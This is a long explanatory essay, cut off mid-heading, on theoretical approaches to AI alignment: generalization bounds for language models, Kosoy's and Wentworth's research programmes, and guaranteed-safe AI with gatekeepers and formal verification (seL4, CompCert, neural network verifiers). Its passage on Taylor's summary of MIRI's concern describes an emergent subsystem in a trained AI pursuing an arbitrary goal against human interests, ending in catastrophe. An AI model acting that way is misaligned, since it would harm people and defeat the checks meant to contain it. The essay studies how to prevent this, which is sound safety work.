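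Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened this kind of bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They also showed that the bound should improve as models get larger, if the number of training tokens grows in step with the number of parameters. In their typical example, the measured loss is about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the bound allows another 1.8. A model with a loss of 2 nats is as uncertain as someone choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, while at 3.8 nats the choice is among about 45. Random guessing would mean choosing among 50,000, so the bound guarantees that the model does far better than chance, but the guarantee is much weaker than observed performance. Finzi and colleagues note that the real gap between training and test loss tends to be extremely small.

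A bound can also beat random guessing without being of much use. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bounds on roughly 10,000 features of a model's internal activity, instead of its parameters. For the smallest GPT-2, the measured loss was 7.37 bits, the bound was 14.84 and random guessing would give 15.62. The bound guarantees that the model does no worse than choosing among about 29,000 equally likely tokens, although in the tests it did as well as choosing among 165. With 32,000 data points instead of 200,000, the bound rose above 20 bits and no longer beat guessing. The result was better for Gemma-2B, a larger model, with a bound of 13.60 bits against 17.97 for guessing.

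The tightest bounds so far apply to a method that developers now use widely, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, started with Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, and proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a "teacher" version of the model on the problems, with many adjustable numbers.
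2. They trained a "student" version to match the teacher while changing the original model only through a very small set of numbers.
3. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five values, so that the change would compress to almost nothing.

The bound depends on the size of the final change, not on how much searching it took to find. The original model doesn't count toward that size because it was fixed before training began. By the formula above, a change of 6,000 bits (less than a kilobyte) has a margin of about 7 percentage points with 450,000 problems and about 3 points with 2.5 million.

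Zhu and colleagues obtained accuracy guarantees for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51% above that of the original model. The students kept 84 to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. The proof assumes that the original model does not depend on the training problems. Some of these problems came from public collections that are several years old, so the original model may have been trained on them. If it was, the guarantee would not strictly hold.

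Shah's example was fair in 2020 but is now out of date, because useful bounds exist for at least one successful method of training language models. But nobody has shown that the compression these bounds require works at the size of the leading systems without losing accuracy.

His larger point holds up better, because these are not the error bounds that someone building on a theory of rationality would need. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee fails if the problems a model is used on differ from those it was trained on. An engineer can get a new guarantee by testing the model on labelled examples of the new problems that she did not use to choose it. But this is the simplest case above, a test on fresh data, which gives a margin of 1.2 points with 10,000 examples and needs no theory of the model. The guarantees also concern averages, so a model could satisfy one and still fail disastrously on a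 rare input.

Average guarantees are also hard to combine. Suppose a task needs ten models to succeed one after another, and each is guaranteed to fail on at most 10% of the inputs it will receive. If the designer doesn't know how their failures are related, she can conclude only that the probability of at least one failure is no more than 10 × 10% = 100%, which is true of any probability. To guarantee a 99% chance of success from such a bound, she would need each model's error rate to be at most 0.1%, and the margins in Zhu and colleagues' results are about a hundred times too wide for that.

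## Which uses of theory need exactness, and which do not?

An engineer who builds on a theory needs to know how wrong it could be, but someone who only wants to think clearly about a subject may need a much less exact one. Rice and Manheim sort the arguments for HRAD into four cases, which require different amounts of exactness.

- Incidental utility: the research teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not it is the best thing to work on.
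- Deconfusion: people can't hope to align advanced AI while they are confused about what agents are and how they reason. HRAD makes them less confused, even if it never produces an exact theory.
- Precise specification: theorists can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, and people can't align advanced AI without one.
- Prediction: theorists can find a theory exact enough to work out roughly how any agent will behave, however it was made, and people can't align advanced AI without one.

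Incidental utility is the easiest to defend because defending it requires no comparison with other research. Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory, argued that it helps people understand how an AI might fail if it makes decisions in a flawed way. But he also warned that such research could do more harm than good by helping people build capable AI sooner, and gave this as one reason he stopped doing it.

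Deconfusion sometimes depends on exact definitions. In 1638 Galileo noticed that every whole number has a square, so there seem to be as many squares as whole numbers, even though most whole numbers aren't squares. In the 1870s Georg Cantor resolved this by defining two collections as equal in size if their members pair off with none left over. But Charles Darwin explained the origin of species in a book with almost no mathematics, and biologists added the equations decades later. Rice and Manheim give both infinity and the origin of animals as examples of past deconfusion, and nobody knows yet which of them agency will resemble.

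### “There exists” and “for all”

Precise specification and prediction differ in how many systems the theory has to cover. Precise specification requires a theory that lets people understand and predict, to their satisfaction, how at least one advanced AI system will act, while prediction requires a theory that does this for all of them.

A bridge builder has a similar advantage over an inspector. She can choose straight beams and standard steel because she knows how to calculate their strength, while the inspector may have to assess whatever design and materials someone else chose.

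However, precise specification helps only if developers build the system that theorists understand, whereas a theory that covered every agent would apply to whatever they build.

### Rice's formula

Issa Rice wrote his compound claim about making HRAD the top priority as a logical formula:

A and (B or (C and D) or E)

The letters stand for these claims:

- A: machine learning safety is unpromising.
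- B: even an imprecise theory of rationality helps.
- C: people can find a precise theory, one that supports at least two further levels.
- D: a precise theory helps.
- E: people can find a precise theory that predicts arbitrary agents.

If A is false, the formula is false. If A and B are both true, it is true. C, D and E don't matter in either case. If A is true, B is false, C is true and D is false, whether the formula is true depends on E.

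The formula is false in all 16 combinations of answers where A is false, but in only 3 of the 16 where A is true. A critic who accepts A therefore has to reject B, E and at least one of C and D. These answers are related, so rejecting several is easier than it sounds. Someone who thinks no precise theory of rationality exists, for example, will reject both C and E.

The formula also favours prediction too much. Rice required that people be able to use a precise theory as well as find it, but he added no such condition to E. A theory might predict any agent correctly but need a century of computing to analyse one neural network. In their later paper, Rice and Manheim acknowledge that critics can also object that having a theory for prediction would not be enough. The paper also adds the condition that AI safety matters, which some people doubt. Steven Pinker, for example, expects people competent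 enough to build advanced AI to be competent enough to test it.

A more serious objection, from a commenter on Rice's original post, is that HRAD could be the top priority as one necessary part of a solution among several. He suggested starting with the research that mainstream AI researchers will have completed by the time they can build advanced AI, then asking what is the least extra research that would make it safe. The priority would be work that is likely to be part of that extra research, can be started now, and would help with the rest without bringing advanced AI sooner.

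Suppose a safe system requires good tests, tools for inspecting networks and a theory of reasoning. If thousands of people are making progress on the tests and tools and ten are working on the theory, the next researcher may do the most good by working on the theory. Machine learning safety is promising in this example, so A is false and Rice's formula gives the wrong answer. But the example assumes that a safe system needs a theory of reasoning, which Dewey and Shah doubted.

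### Who wants which kind of theory?

Most of MIRI's arguments are for deconfusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, thought that deconfusion and precise specification both described its aims roughly correctly. He expected mathematics to also improve people's informal descriptions of reasoning, partly by showing them that they had been using the wrong concepts. He did not think anyone could have a theory that predicts arbitrary agents by the time advanced AI first arrives. Demski hopes that people will one day build agents from parts they understand, which fits precise specification.

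Richard Ngo was also excited about deconfusion, and he was happy for the resulting theory to be imprecise. He objected to using precise technical research to find an imprecise theory, and wanted HRAD to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic. Yudkowsky, by contrast, supported precise technical research even though he expected only its simple core to carry over. The two could agree on how exact the final theory should be and still disagree about which research to do now.

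Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to think MIRI was aiming for it. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said he was mainly working towards prediction. He believed the case for HRAD based on prediction was correct and enough to make HRAD by far the highest priority, but he didn't think the argument for HRAD needed it.

### Can a theory cover every agent?

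Vanessa Kosoy considered prediction too ambitious. She said that analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable, and cited Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose an inspector had a procedure that could always determine whether a program will ever send a certain command. She could take any program, modify it to run without sending the command, and add a line at the end that sends it. The new program would send the command if and only if the original finishes. Her procedure could then determine whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

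Prediction is still possible under the theorem, because a procedure can give correct answers for many programs and "don't know" for the rest. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to a neural network that produces each answer in a fixed number of steps, since an inspector could in principle try every input. But there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which is too many to try. Kosoy concluded that theorists would need at least some constraints on how the agent is designed.

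Wentworth had a less exact kind of prediction in mind. In a passage that Rice and Manheim quote, he compares his goal to statistical mechanics, the theory that explains heat and pressure by the average behaviour of molecules. Physicists could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can't predict much of interest without statistical mechanics.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) explains what makes a gas predictable. Each molecular collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, so an observer's detailed knowledge of them soon becomes useless for predicting the gas. Only a few quantities that collisions don't change still help: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. Wentworth argues that a superintelligence would face the same limit, because it comes from the gas rather than the observer.

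Even statistical mechanics doesn't cover every arrangement of molecules. If the molecules all started out flying side by side, straight back and forth between two walls, they would never collide and the usual predictions would fail. Physicists can ignore this case because it practically never happens by chance. But neural networks don't arise by chance, because a training program selects them for high scores.

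Wentworth therefore wants laws about systems produced by selection processes, such as evolution or training. Such laws are constraints of the kind Kosoy asked for, but they apply to an agent's origin instead of its design. His example in AXRP's 2022 interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* is that living things are consistently modular, meaning their parts interact more internally than with each other. Neural networks seem to be modular too. But he thought researchers lacked even a good definition of modularity, and that theorems based on a poor one would need many assumptions and prove little.

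Wentworth also uses existing systems to test theories about ideal agents. The coherence theorems seem to imply that a market nobody can exploit should maximise some utility function. But the price at which a market will exchange Apple shares for Google shares can depend on how it came to hold its current shares, because earlier trades may have enriched people who prefer Apple. Two markets with identical holdings can therefore make different trades. Nobody can exploit either market, yet no single utility function describes how they trade. Wentworth therefore corrected the theorems, which had assumed that this history doesn't matter.

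### Kosoy's three plans

Kosoy prefers to classify theoretical work by the strength of the guarantee it could give.

- Plan A needs a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm is aligned. A solid body of theory and evidence, as in cryptography, would also do.
- Plan B needs the definition, a practical algorithm, and a different algorithm that is impractical but provably aligned. Informal arguments and experiments then have to show that the practical one is about as well aligned.
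- Plan C needs rigorous models of every way the system could fail, along with informal arguments and experiments, inspired by the theory, to show that a particular algorithm avoids them.

The comparison with cryptography makes Plan A less absolute than it sounds, because banks rely on ciphers that no one has proved unbreakable. Cryptographers trust these ciphers because breaking them would require solving problems, such as factoring very large numbers, that people have failed for decades to solve efficiently.

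Kosoy wrote that a sane civilisation would not build advanced AI until it could carry out Plan A. In the real world, she would use the best plan that is ready by the time competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. Another commenter struggled to see how anyone could define alignment to humans mathematically, since this seemed to require extracting human values in a clean form. Kosoy replied with examples of what such a definition could look like, and Plans A and B depend on someone completing one.

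**Plan B and Q-learning.** Kosoy's analogy for Plan B is Q-learning, the method that DeepMind adapted to play Atari games. In its original form, the program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is its estimate of the total future reward if it takes the action and then acts as well as possible. After an action that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the program updates the entry:

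Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the new state. The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the step size α sets how far the entry moves. Suppose the entry is 2, the reward is 1, the best entry in the new state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6, so the entry moves halfway from 2 to 4.6, which is 3.3.

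Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under these conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards stay within fixed limits.
- What happens next depends only on the current state and action.
- The program keeps trying every action in every state, without end.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares do not.

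Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy the last condition. They add up to enough to correct any bad starting value, and they shrink fast enough for random noise to average out. The table converges because of the discount of 0.9. If no entry is wrong by more than 10, the average target is wrong by at most 0.9 × 10 = 9, so errors shrink as the updates continue.

The table is impractical for Atari games. DeepMind's program took four frames of 84 by 84 pixels as input, and each pixel could be any of 256 shades of grey, so there were about 10⁶⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and trains it towards the same target. The network can estimate values for screens it was not trained on, but the proof no longer applies, because changing a weight to correct one estimate also changes others.

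For example, suppose a robot moves from a corridor to an office and never earns any reward, so the correct value of both places is 0. A very simple network with one weight, w, estimates the corridor's value as w and the office's as 2w. If w is 1, the target for the corridor is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the program raises w towards it. But raising w also raises the office's estimated value, which raises the next target. If nearly all the training data come from the corridor and each update covers a tenth of the gap, w grows by about 8% per update and is over 2,000 after 100 updates. If a table stored the two values separately, the corridor's entry would approach 0.9 times the office's entry and stop there.

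DeepMind's engineers made deep Q-learning more stable without a proof that it converges. They stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, and they held the targets fixed for thousands of steps at a time. Theorists have since proved convergence for some restricted versions.

This is good evidence that a provable algorithm can be a useful template for a practical one. It is weaker evidence that Plan B would be safe. A program that plays Atari badly gets a low score, so engineers can see when the analogy with the table has failed, but a system that is no longer aligned might still get high scores. The case for its safety would then depend mostly on Plan B's informal arguments, however exact the proof about the impractical algorithm was.

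Kosoy illustrated Plan C with overfitting, which means learning accidental patterns in the training data. Theorists can describe this failure exactly. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how easily a family of classifiers can overfit. It is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

Some classifiers draw a straight line through a plane and label one side positive and the other negative. If three points form a triangle, lines can produce all eight possible labellings. If four points form a square, no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other, and every other arrangement of four points also has a labelling that no line can produce. The VC dimension of these classifiers is therefore 3. A perfect fit to three points in a triangle is no evidence of a real pattern, because some line would have fitted any labels, but a perfect fit to a thousand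 points is good evidence. In general, the possible gap between performance on training data and on new data shrinks roughly with √(d/m), where d is the VC dimension and m is the number of examples.

Kosoy argued that concepts such as VC dimension help people reason more precisely about overfitting, even if they can't calculate them for a practical system. Neural networks show the limits of this reasoning. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels almost perfectly. Networks of the same design still classify new pictures well when trained on the correct labels. An engineer who rejected methods for having a high VC dimension would have rejected one of the most successful methods in AI.

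Plan C also requires models of all possible failures. Theorists could describe every known failure exactly and still be unable to show that their list was complete.

### Reasoning that nobody specified

Jessica Taylor's distinction between top-level and subsystem reasoning helps explain why MIRI wanted an exact theory of reasoning. Top-level reasoning is the reasoning designers understand because they chose the algorithm. Subsystem reasoning arises from that algorithm, and by default the designers don't understand how it works.

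AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players. Its designers specified the tree search, the training by gradient descent and the games it played against itself, but not how its policy network picks out promising moves. Taylor thought the network might do something like predicting the consequences of moves.

Taylor summarised MIRI's main concern roughly as follows:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future will be good at choosing actions by their consequences.
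2. By default, designers won't know how to specify this kind of reasoning, so it will emerge in a subsystem.
3. A subsystem that reasons this way will probably have some arbitrary goal that conflicts with human interests.
4. The result will be a catastrophe.

MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning that designers could put at the top level. Taylor noted that they would still have to give it the right goal, so highly reliable agent design (HRAD) would not solve the whole problem.

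She thought that top-level algorithms then accounted for most of what AI systems achieved by planning, including AlphaGo's play. Results from the later AlphaGo Zero partly support her view. DeepMind rated it at 5,185 points with its search algorithm and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven. But even without search, the network was almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues also found that the network in Leela, a strong chess program, represents good moves two turns ahead before choosing the current one, although nobody had programmed it to look ahead.

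Soares clarified that he thought developers could build a highly capable system without understanding good reasoning. He would have been less worried if they could not, because he thought systems built without that understanding would be much harder to align. This was why he thought people needed the theory for safety.

The concern is least certain at the third step. A network can look ahead in chess without having a goal of its own outside the game. Another researcher who replied to Taylor expected subsystems to become more capable than the algorithms around them, but thought they would be a pile of hacks with no simple description. If that is right, a theory of ideal reasoning would do little to explain them. To use the theory, designers would have to keep the important reasoning at the top level, and they would need a reason to expect the resulting system to perform as well as one that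 learned its own methods.

### Kosoy's programme in 2026

Kosoy studies algorithms that designers could specify and prove things about. Her undated grant application, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, describes her work with Alexander Appel. One of their main subjects is learning in a world with other agents, where a learner can't expect any of its hypotheses to describe everything correctly.

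The problem is a form of misspecification. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes the other is using a strategy from a certain list. The best strategy for learning to play against everything on the list may not be on it. If Alice uses that strategy, Bob's assumption is false.

*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) deals with this by using hypotheses that describe the world only partly. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly chooses an option and sees the outcome. In a robust bandit problem, a hypothesis might be only that the left machine pays between 40p and 60p on average and the right one between 30p and 90p. An adversary can choose any payouts within those limits and change them every round. Someone who knew the true hypothesis could still count on an average of 40p per round by always choosing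 the left machine. The learner's regret is how far its expected total falls short of the total that person could count on. The bent coin from earlier would cause no trouble here if one hypothesis were that heads comes up between 60% and 90% of the time.

Kosoy had shown that, for a large class of such problems, a learner can keep its regret over T rounds to about √T, but not that the learner could run in a reasonable time. She and Pathak found an algorithm that achieves both for a special case, with a running time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of rounds. Their earlier method had a regret of about T^(2/3), and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved this to √T. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

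The special case is narrow. The options and the outcomes must each form a ball, in any number of dimensions, and both the rewards and the limits on the adversary must be linear. If the outcomes form a simplex instead (a triangle, in two dimensions), the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most of the hardness results concern choosing the best option when the learner already knows the true hypothesis, but in one constructed case that choice is easy and learning is still hard.

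Kosoy and Pathak call their paper "a small step" towards solving alignment. It gives the kind of result Plan A requires, an algorithm that is both practical and proven, but for a much easier problem than alignment. The learner still needs at least one of its partial descriptions to be true. An earlier paper by Appel and Kosoy, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), covers a wider range of problems, including some where actions change the learner's situation, but doesn't address computing time.

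Other researchers have begun to build agents on the same ideas, which Kosoy and Appel developed under the name infra-Bayesianism. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they call the first proof of concept in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Their agent considers a set of possible worlds without giving each a probability, and chooses the action with the best worst case. In an environment with this kind of uncertainty, it had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. So far it can handle only problems in which the agent's situation never changes, such as choosing among slot machines.

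### Wentworth's programme in 2025

Wentworth wants to understand concepts well enough to find them inside a trained network, including one that would make a good goal, and then redirect the network's own search towards that goal. His main result with David Lorell gives conditions under which two agents can translate their concepts into each other's terms. They call a concept that meets these conditions a natural latent.

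Suppose someone tosses a bent coin 2,000 times and records the tosses in two notebooks of 1,000 each. The coin's bias is approximately a natural latent because it satisfies two conditions:

- A reader can estimate it from either notebook alone, to within about 1.6 percentage points.
- Once she knows the bias, reading one notebook doesn't help her predict the other.

*Natural Latents* (2025) proves that conditions of this kind are necessary and sufficient to guarantee a translation between the concepts of two agents who make the same predictions. The agents would still have to work out which words correspond to which concepts. The theorem matters for AI because a network might make good predictions using concepts that people don't recognise. If a concept is a natural latent for both the network and its designers, a translation is guaranteed to exist.

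In his 2025 update, Wentworth describes natural latents as a major foothold on the problem and says he and Lorell are still looking for the next one. The theory might identify the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as the temperature and volume of a gas, but it reveals little about how they are related. It also doesn't explain how a network represents what it learns. His *Toward Statistical Mechanics Of Interfaces Under Selection Pressure* considers a simpler version of that question, in which a training process designs two electronic components that have to work together. Wentworth says the work is not a solid result and probably not the right approach. He also says anyone trying to apply the work on natural latents directly to language models is probably very confused.

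Wentworth defends the focus on theory by claiming that engineering typically works well in exactly the fields where people already understand the foundations. Newcomen's and Watt's steam engines are clear counterexamples. He argues more convincingly that theory can greatly narrow an engineer's search, as Carnot's did for later engines.

One reader of the update objected that concepts such as love and humour depend on how human minds work, so a network with a different structure might have no natural equivalent. This is a serious problem for a plan to find a good goal among a network's concepts, because the theorem gives no guarantee for concepts that are not natural latents. The same reader thought Wentworth was trying to derive a general theory from too few examples and should study many particular concepts first. Wentworth and Lorell do check their mathematics against ordinary physical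 systems such as gases, but gases have no goals, so success there is only limited evidence that they could find the goals of a neural network.

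## Can a proof vouch for the machine that is actually built?

Kosoy and Wentworth want exact theories of learners or agents. Other researchers think designers don't need such a theory if they describe the task and its surroundings exactly. The AI system could then reach its decisions by any method, however obscure, as long as someone can prove that no decision breaks a stated rule.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this family of approaches its name. Such a system needs three components:

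- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. It must show what could happen after each output, in enough detail to express the safety rule.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in every case the world model allows, or that its probability of failing is below some limit.

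None of these requires a theory of intelligence. A neural network that nobody understands could produce a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a much simpler program could check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety each would provide. World models range from none at all, through trained simulators that nobody can inspect, to simplified models proved consistent with the laws of physics. Verifiers range from casual testing to proofs that people can read. Only the top three of the eleven verifier levels give the strong guarantees the paper aims for.

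One historical argument for guarantees comes from bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. After engineers understood the theory better, fewer than 0.4% collapsed per decade. Theory surely helped, but so did better steel and regular inspection, and these figures don't separate the effects.

### A tank and its certificate

Suppose a tank is 100 cm deep and the water must never rise above 90 cm. Once a minute, a controller reads a level sensor and then opens or shuts the inlet valve. The world model makes three assumptions:

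- While the valve is open, the water rises by at most 3 cm a minute.
- While the valve is shut, the water does not rise.
- The sensor's reading is always within 1 cm of the true level.

This model deliberately leaves out how much water people use and how likely anything is. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism, and the proof has to cover everything the model allows. Kosoy's partial descriptions of slot machines work the same way.

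The specification is that the level never exceeds 90 cm. The controller opens the valve only when the reading is below 85. The certificate is a stronger claim, that a level which starts at or below 89 cm will stay there. To check it, the verifier needs to consider two cases:

1. If the reading is below 85, the true level is below 86. After a minute with the valve open, it is still below 89.
2. If the reading is 85 or more, the controller shuts the valve. The water doesn't rise, so it stays at or below 89.

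If the level is at or below 89 when a minute begins, it is therefore also at or below 89 when the minute ends, and it never reaches 90. This short calculation covers every possible pattern of water use for an unlimited time, which no amount of testing could do. If the designer had set the threshold at 88 instead of 85, the check would have failed, because a reading of 87.9 could mean a true level of 88.9, and the water could then reach 91.9.

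Now suppose a neural network controls the valve to save electricity. The engineer can put a simple program, called a gatekeeper, between the network and the valve. The gatekeeper blocks any command to open the valve when the reading is 85 or more. The same certificate then holds whatever the network does.

However, the certificate doesn't cover these events:

- A piece of grit jams the valve open.
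- The sensor sticks at 60 cm.
- The water company raises the pressure, and the tank fills at 5 cm a minute.
- Rain comes in through a broken lid.
- An installer fits a program meant for a deeper tank.

In all of these cases, the water can rise above 90 cm even though the theorem is correct. The specification may also omit something important. For example, a controller that keeps the valve shut forever satisfies it but leaves the building without water.

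The engineer can add some of these events to the model. Suppose the valve may take up to two extra minutes to shut. The water could then start just under 1 cm above the threshold and rise for three minutes, or 9 cm, so she has to lower the threshold to 80. If the valve may never shut, no threshold is low enough, and she needs a second valve or an overflow pipe. Writing the model down helps her discover this, but she has to think of the grit first.

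Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for allowing for mistakes in the model. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a system that someone has proved safe in the model will remain safe for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the tank's model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing each minute, this gives about 99.9% for a day but only 59% for a year. The engineer has to estimate ε from experience with valves and sensors, because the proof doesn't provide it.

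### What proof has done for software

It is easier to prove things about software than about a water tank because a program is already written in a formal language. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what they believed was the first proof of correctness for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine every other program. The seL4 kernel is small, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions.

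The team wrote an abstract specification of how the kernel should respond to every request from a program. They then proved, using software that checks each step, that the C code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop. The team treated programs running on the kernel much as the tank's model treats people drawing water. They allowed those programs to do anything, so the proof covers malicious programs without a theory of how attackers behave.

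The proof is 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and methods that others could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken only 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues expected that a similar proof for another kernel would take about 6. Before they began verifying the C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for other processors had exposed 16 defects in it. Verification found another 144. The kernel was new and had few users, so this doesn't show that proof finds more defects than years of heavy use would, but 144 is a lot for such a short program.

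The seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. It also left out the code that starts the kernel, which made up 1,200 of the 8,700 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. Researchers later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer have to trust the compiler. The seL4 website still lists the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware among the proof's assumptions.

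Hardware doesn't always work as its designers intended. In 2014 researchers showed that a program can change bits in some memory chips by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows, because electrical disturbance leaks from one row to the next. The attack, called Rowhammer, can change data the program has no permission to touch. A proof about C code can't rule out this attack if the proof assumes memory keeps what the program stored.

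Klein and colleagues also anticipated the objection that their proof only shows that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They agreed that the specification might not describe what users want. But they argued that people can examine the specification more easily than the C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is about a third of the size when both are written in the same notation.

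#### Random tests of compilers

A study of compilers compares software with and without proofs more directly. A compiler translates a program into instructions for the processor. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve the program's meaning.

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah described Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and checked whether their outputs differed. Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers, and every compiler they tested had some.

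CompCert's errors were in parts that its proof didn't cover. For example, in C, −1 <= (1 && x) is always true because (1 && x) is either 0 or 1. CompCert's unverified first stage treated the numbers as unsigned, which turned −1 into 4,294,967,295 and made the comparison false. Leroy later extended the proof to cover this kind of conversion.

Another error came from the formal description of the processor. It left out the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, much as the tank's model left out the grit, so CompCert could produce an instruction with a number that didn't fit. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the faulty instruction.

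The other compilers had many bugs in their middle stages, which rearrange programs to make them faster. The seL4 website quotes the Utah team as finding no such bugs in CompCert after about six years of processor time. CompCert rearranges programs less aggressively than the larger compilers, which leaves fewer opportunities for mistakes. Even so, the result is strong evidence that proof removes errors from the parts it covers, because the team used the same kind of test on compilers with and without proofs.

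### How far proofs reach into neural networks

A gatekeeper removes the need to prove anything about the network behind it, but only if a simple program can recognise an unsafe output. Otherwise, engineers may want a proof about the network itself.

Suppose a network takes an input x between −1 and 1 and has two neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. A simple verifier bounds each neuron separately. Each is at most 1, so this shows only that the output is at most 2. If the verifier checks negative and nonnegative inputs separately, one neuron is always 0 in each case and the other is at most 1, so the output never exceeds 1 and the proof succeeds.

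A network with 300 neurons of this type could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most of them by calculating tighter limits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a more efficient method to prove properties of networks of this size for ACAS Xu, an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. One property was that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching.

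Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Recent competitions have included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The language model LLaMA2-70B is about 500 times larger. For image classifiers, the usual task is to prove that no small change to the pixels of one picture will change the network's answer.

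Such proofs establish little about pictures that differ more, and size is only part of the reason. Engineers could define "close, directly ahead and approaching" in terms of the ACAS Xu network's inputs, but nobody can write a formula for all the grids of pixels that show a pedestrian, so researchers prove properties they can define instead.

Even these narrow proofs can fail to describe the network that actually runs. Many verifiers treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, as in the earlier example of 0.1 + 0.2. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that this matters in practice by finding pictures that changed a network's answer within a range where a verifier had supposedly proved that no such pictures existed.

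#### Compact proofs

Language models use the transformer design, but researchers have proved facts about only very small transformers. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained tiny transformers to pick the largest number from a short list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove how accurate the network is by testing them all. Testing every input quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer.

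"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" looks for shorter proofs based on how a network works. The networks it studies find the largest number in a list by paying most attention to that number and copying it to the output. A proof that shows from the weights that this mechanism works for a whole class of lists doesn't need to check each list. The paper tests 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed lower accuracy, but a better understanding of the mechanism improved the guarantee.

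The main obstacle was that the weights only roughly follow the mechanism. If a calculation contains a hundred independent irregularities of 0.01 in either direction, their total is typically about 0.1, but a short proof that doesn't examine them individually has to allow for a total of 1. In a large network, these allowances could make the guarantee too loose to be useful.

Another approach is to replace the network with a program that can be proved correct. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark described an automated method that worked out how a network added numbers, rewrote the algorithm in Python and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. He called this a toy example. The method depends on the network having learned something that fits in a short program, and Ngo doubted that intelligence in general does. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the guaranteed safe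 AI paper, agreed that directly verifying transformers probably isn't practical, and prefers gatekeepers for this reason.

### Is the world too complicated to model?

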